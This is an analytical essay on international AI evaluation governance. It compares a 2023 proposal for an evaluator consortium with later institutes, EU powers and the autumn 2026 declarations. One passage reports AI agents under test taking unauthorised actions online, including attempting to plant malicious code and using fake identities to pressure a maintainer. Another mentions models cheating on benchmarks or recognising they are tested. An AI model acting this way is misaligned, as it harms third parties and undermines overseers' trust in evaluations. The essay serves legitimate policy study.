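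Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. More than half of each group wanted treaties, intergovernmental organisations or NGOs to manage the risks of advanced AI. Only about 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts chose technology companies. The result groups treaties with NGOs, so it does not show which kind of international body people want, and it supports a binding regulator as much as a voluntary consortium. The experts who took part were also only 1.5 per cent of the 8,000 invited.

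### One hub or many

The idea of a central institution returned in September 2026, when the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for stronger controls on frontier AI. They wanted mandatory testing before release and proposed exploring an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports mandatory testing but has doubts about the institution.

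Komaitis's model is the internet, where separate organisations handle technical standards, addresses and domain names, and no single body runs everything. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, incident-response teams formed in many countries and sectors, and from 1990 the forum FIRST connected them. Komaitis wants AI evaluation to grow this way, with expertise close to where people use the systems. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a problem with a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

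Gruetzemacher and colleagues also admire FIRST, and their consortium would leave testing spread among its members. Komaitis wants common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models, which someone would have to organise. The two plans differ most in how much they centralise power. The consortium would control certificates, assignments and the prices of frontier evaluations, so if developers captured it, every evaluator would suffer. A network with several accrediting bodies would be harder to capture, but developers could then look for the most lenient accreditor, and the race to the bottom would shift from evaluators to accreditors.

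### Paying evaluators from a common fund

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that risk assessments are more trustworthy when assessors have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. The consortium would have trouble meeting this standard, since developers could join it and their fees might fund it. Gruetzemacher had earlier described AI governance as a "super wicked" problem, a term for policy problems in which, among other things, the people trying to solve the problem are also causing it. Developers in the consortium would fit that description. But excluding them would not make evaluators fully independent, because evaluators would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

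Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, offer a better answer to the payment problem than anything in the 2023 paper. They point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its books and earning millions from it in consulting fees. To avoid a repeat, they propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest ones. Five companies of that size would contribute $50 million to $250 million in total. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have to rotate away from a company after a set period.

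The pooled fund's income would depend on how much companies invest, so unlike a consortium funded by evaluators' fees, it would gain nothing from frequent or expensive evaluations. An assessor would not lose a customer by reporting bad news. Non-profit management might also reduce the antitrust problem. But companies would still decide whether to contribute, and could threaten to stop. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money, which would give the industry considerable influence at the start. The fund also could not force a developer to open its models to the assessor the fund had chosen. Koivula and Tlaie do say that assessors must have sufficient access, and they want penalties for companies that retaliate against them.

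### How the consortium could fail

Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that if evaluators or developers gained too much power, the consortium could become a lobbying group that used its contacts with policymakers on their behalf. To prevent this, they propose a governing body that includes policymakers, academics and experts on each type of risk, but they concede that AI companies could offer many of these people higher salaries.

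The consortium could also end up writing standards that nobody enforces. This might happen if it worked poorly with regulators, if countries outside the West saw it as a Western project, or if its expertise fell behind the industry's, which is especially likely because well-paid posts are scarce.

Some consortia that pooled patents failed because firms had too little reason to take part, and some research consortia collapsed after a dominant member left. An evaluation consortium founded today could collapse in the same way if METR left. Members could also join only to learn from others, or to shape the tests in their own interest. International organisations often end because of a war or an economic crisis, or because they never grow. Others become "zombies", which still exist but make no real progress, usually because their best staff have left or member states have turned them into political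 tools.

Even a well-run consortium would leave large gaps. It would need to be able to evaluate open-source projects, but it would not be responsible for finding developers who avoided evaluation. The proposal suggests that controls on computing power could help find them, but acknowledges that much of the necessary infrastructure does not exist. Open models also complicate a joint pause, because developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

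States that refuse to take part are another gap, and the authors expect distrust between East and West to make it hard for Western countries to verify evaluations of Eastern developers. Slight evidence suggests this may be too pessimistic. Brundage and colleagues note that Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework mentions third-party auditing, so the absence of specialised Chinese evaluators may not reflect political opposition to auditing.

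### Few citations and an unfinished plan

The paper seems to have had a quiet reception. One outside work that cites it, *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), presents a mathematical model of how well tests track dangerous AI. The model places dangers on a single scale of severity and gives each part of the scale a test sensitivity, the rate at which evaluators detect that a system has reached it. If the sensitivity is a constant r and a system has gone a distance d past a danger threshold, the chance that the tests reveal this is 1 − exp(−r × d).

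With invented values of r = 0.5 and d = 2, the chance that evaluators notice is about 63 per cent. If competition between developers halved the sensitivity, the chance would fall to 39 per cent, and the system would have to go twice as far past the threshold to bring it back to 63 per cent. The model shows why underinvesting in testing is dangerous, but its single scale cannot represent the 2023 paper's criticism that evaluators neglect whole categories of risk.

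Bova and colleagues use the consortium paper for its overview of the field. They agree that many of the problems it identified remain, including the race to the bottom and the difficulty of expanding evaluation fast enough. They do not take up its solution, and instead refer readers to Ho and colleagues for proposals on international coordination. Even Gruetzemacher's own 2024 survey, which uses the same broad idea of societal-scale risk, leaves the consortium paper out of its main list of references.

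Parts of the plan resemble several later proposals, such as the calls for accreditation from the Frontier Model Forum and from Thurnherr and colleagues. Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir of Apollo Research, one of Thurnherr's co-authors, also co-wrote the consortium paper. But the resemblance is poor evidence that the plan influenced these proposals, because Hadfield and Clark had already proposed licensing private regulators, and others had suggested certification for AI before 2023.

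Gruetzemacher and colleagues ended their paper with a plan in six steps:

1. Collect feedback from AI researchers, think tanks and potential stakeholders.
2. Continue research on similar organisations.
3. Hold a workshop with experts and future stakeholders on how to structure the consortium.
4. Assemble a new team to use the feedback and help prepare a detailed plan.
5. Seek funding for that plan.
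6. Form the consortium, choose its boards and executives, and have evaluators join and begin work.

There is no clear public evidence that Gruetzemacher and colleagues completed any of these steps, though they could have continued privately. They took the shorter version of the paper to SoLaR, an academic workshop, in 2023. This may have brought them some feedback, but it was not the planning meeting in the third step. No consortium of the kind they described is known to have formed.

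They had also suggested smaller ways to start if support was lacking. A few willing evaluators and at least one frontier developer could run a pilot to show that coordination works, or the consortium could begin with standards alone. The authors worried that a body limited to standards might never take on more. The AI Evaluator Forum somewhat resembles the standards-first option, but there is no sign that its founders got the idea from the 2023 paper. That may matter little to the authors, who wrote that the need for coordination was a more important lesson than the need for a consortium.

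## What governments have built since, compared with the proposal

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit at the start of November 2023, between the first and third versions of the paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. They discuss only the British institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose work they thought a consortium could complement. The Taskforce already had links to evaluators, and the paper's table lists it as a partner of RAND and of the group now called METR.

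Official bodies have since taken on parts of what the consortium would have done. There is no evidence that any of them worked from the 2023 paper.

### Two institutes that test models themselves

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Unlike the proposed consortium, it runs its own tests. It reported early on that it had tested four large language models from major companies, examined several models before their release and begun joint testing with its American counterpart. It also published Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

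Running tests also exposes the institute to the risks of testing. In July 2026, AI agents it was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Wählisch (2026) reports in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute's own staff discovered and disclosed the behaviour. The 2023 paper warned that safety evaluations can create risks of their own, but gave leaked data as its example.

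The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, strengthen its safeguards, allow further testing or delay a release. Wählisch points out that an institute may lose a company's cooperation if it criticises the company too forcefully, a pressure that private evaluators also face. Companies can also cite government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the institute found or how they responded.

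In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the voluntary arrangement was already under strain. The administration reversed its decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute regained access after 17 days.

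For those 17 days, Ziosi and colleagues seemed right to warn that a state institute may get deep access only to its own country's models. A consortium might have done no better, because it would have had no treaty to support it and the White House could have asked American developers to withhold models from the consortium's evaluators too.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. The institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it later renegotiated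 them to fit the new administration's priorities. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. With agreements covering five large developers, CAISI is well placed to notice when several companies' models share a dangerous ability.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Other countries can hardly align their tests with the framework without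 seeing its rules.

NIST also founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium, whose name resembles the proposal's. NIST (2023) invited members on 2 November 2023, 11 days after the proposal's first version appeared, so the resemblance more likely comes from ideas common at the time than from borrowing. Any organisation interested in AI safety could apply if it had expertise, products, data or models to contribute. Members would sign a research agreement with NIST, work together on ways to test AI, and in some cases provide infrastructure or host researchers.

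Like the proposed consortium, NIST's could bring developers and evaluators together. But it belonged to one country's government and was set up for research and discussion. Its announced role did not include certifying evaluators, assigning them to models or organising a pause.

### The Network's advice to evaluators

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network first met in San Francisco. Shortly before that meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, advised it to choose urgent work that suited the institutes' skills and benefited from collaboration, such as agreeing on standards. Members have tested models jointly, including in a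 2025 exercise on AI agents.

In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. Members then published a list of agreed practices and open questions. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed a first guidance document, *Best Practice*.

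The guidance is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests and have software, often another AI model, grade the answers. Evaluators should first decide why they are testing a model and define which ability they want to measure. They should then check that the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures that ability. A benchmark provides little information if all the best models score near the top, and its results can be misleading if developers trained a model on its questions.

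The most detailed advice concerns elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities so that the test can measure them. A poor prompt can hide an ability, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the model does well on particular questions will overestimate the ability. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for first experiments, 150 to tune the prompts and settings, and the other 46 for the final score. According to the guidance, tuning on the questions used for the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

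When an AI model does the grading, evaluators should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. They should also run several trials of each question, report how uncertain the result is, and keep full logs with the model's version and settings so that others can check the work. Reading the transcripts can reveal that a model cheated, for instance by finding the answers online, or that it recognised it was being tested.

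Members have published shorter pieces alongside the guidance. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the site of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) adds that the Canadian institute would withhold details that could help an attacker or spoil a later test. This is useful progress on reporting standards, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought might be even more urgent than standards for the tests themselves.

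However, the guidance leaves out most of the work that the consortium would have given its best evaluators. It does not cover red teaming, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also does not explain how to interpret results. In the 2023 paper's terms, it suits fringe AI systems better than frontier ones. The July incident in Britain shows why guidance on agents is needed, and the Network plans to work on that next.

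Evaluators are also free to ignore the guidance. The Network does not inspect their work or certify those who follow the guidance, so careful evaluators have no official way to distinguish themselves from careless ones. Some may skip steps because they cannot afford them, and the Network has not settled which steps matter most on a small budget. The French institute suggests that evaluators first ask what decision the results will inform, then run light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

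### European powers and the American dispute over licences

The European Commission has the enforcement powers that the British institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

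The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has a Network of Evaluators, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In those cases a public authority chooses the evaluator, much as the consortium would have done. But this power covers only the Commission's own evaluations, and developers still organise most of the testing before a release.

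*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a dedicated group, within the bodies created by the EU's AI Act, to set standards for evaluating general-purpose AI. Evaluations would have to measure what they were supposed to measure, predict behaviour outside the test, give results that others could reproduce, and be usable on different models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires the first three, though that does not show that the proposal influenced it. The taskforce would have been narrower than the consortium, but it would have had a law to work with from the beginning.

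In the United States, the question of who may evaluate AI models has reached Congress. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and licensing is one of the disputed points.

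The race to the bottom that Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared is a reason to license evaluators, but evaluators are scarce, and a slow or demanding licensing process could leave too few of them to do the work. A government could also use licences to exclude evaluators whose findings it disliked. The consortium's certificates would have protected evaluators from this better than a national licence, provided that governments accepted the certificates.

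Britain might get certificates by a different route. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for evaluators in sensitive fields, such as critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service then certify firms that meet them. Their aim is partly commercial, since a certificate would help British firms win contracts.

### Function by function

The table compares the consortium's main functions with what official bodies were doing by late 2026.

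| Function in the 2023 proposal | Who does it now | How far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary between developers, evaluators and governments | The British and American institutes; the Network between institutes | The institutes test models by agreement with developers, and the Network shares methods | An international hub that developers and independent evaluators can join |
| Shared standards | The Network, NIST and the EU | Detailed advice on automated tests; European requirements for the quality of evaluations | Common standards for red teaming, and a duty to follow them outside the EU |
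| Certification of evaluators | No international body | A suggestion in Britain and a dispute in the US Congress | A certificate that several countries recognise |
| Assignment of work | The European Commission, for its own evaluations | It can appoint independent experts | Someone to divide tests among evaluators and cover neglected risks |
| Coordinated response to a dangerous finding | No single body | Some reporting of incidents to governments | An agreement on when developers pause together, and who can end the pause |
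| Enforcement | The European Commission | It can restrict market access and impose fines | Comparable powers in Britain, and any means of enforcement across borders |

Governments have made the most progress on standards. They have also taken enforcement further than the consortium could have alone. They have made the least progress on certification and assignment, which the proposal relied on to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI do not solve this problem, because the companies chose them.

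Governments still respond to dangerous findings mostly on their own. For example, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A government that receives such a report can warn others, but a warning is much weaker than a coordinated pause.

Membership explains some of these differences. The Network's members are nine countries and the EU, while the consortium's would have been developers and evaluators. Companies and civil society groups attended the Network's meeting in Seoul as guests. The Network therefore avoids the conflicts of interest that developers would have brought into the consortium, but evaluators have no vote on the guidance meant for them, and the Network cannot commit a developer to anything.

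The Network also lacks the worldwide membership that the proposal called for. China and India are not members, although India has its own institute. Kenya is the only African member.

### The calls for international action in autumn 2026

There were three appeals for more in autumn 2026. Finland and Norway led the first, the September call that Komaitis criticised for its interest in a central institution. Its proposals included two of the consortium's functions, shared standards and a coordinated response. The response would bring states together, whereas the consortium would have contacted developers directly. The call also included mandatory testing and verification, which would require more power than the consortium would have had. Komaitis's list of tasks for the institution did not include certifying evaluators or dividing work among them.

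Nine governments and nine companies signed the second appeal, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. The governments included Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any specialised evaluator. The declaration mentions several earlier efforts, such as the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but not the 2023 proposal.

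The declaration is strongest on shared standards. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including technical standards and test methods, and give the Network a role in making results comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols and test results. This would partly provide the forum for evaluators that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found missing in 2023.

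On coordinated response, the signatories want rapid alerts and timely sharing of information about serious incidents, including between competing companies. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down their own models, even during training, but they do not promise to pause together. Governments also offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, a task suggested for the consortium in the 2023 paper.

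The signatories leave the intermediary's role open and agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Enforcement stays with national authorities. The declaration calls for "qualified independent evaluators", but does not establish who would judge their qualifications or assign them to models. Developers need to support them only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves considerable room to refuse.

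António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the third appeal on 23 November. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) that Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. An overseer outside the companies could enforce common rules if governments gave it real powers. Unlike the Paris signatories, Guterres set a deadline, which falls in November 2027.
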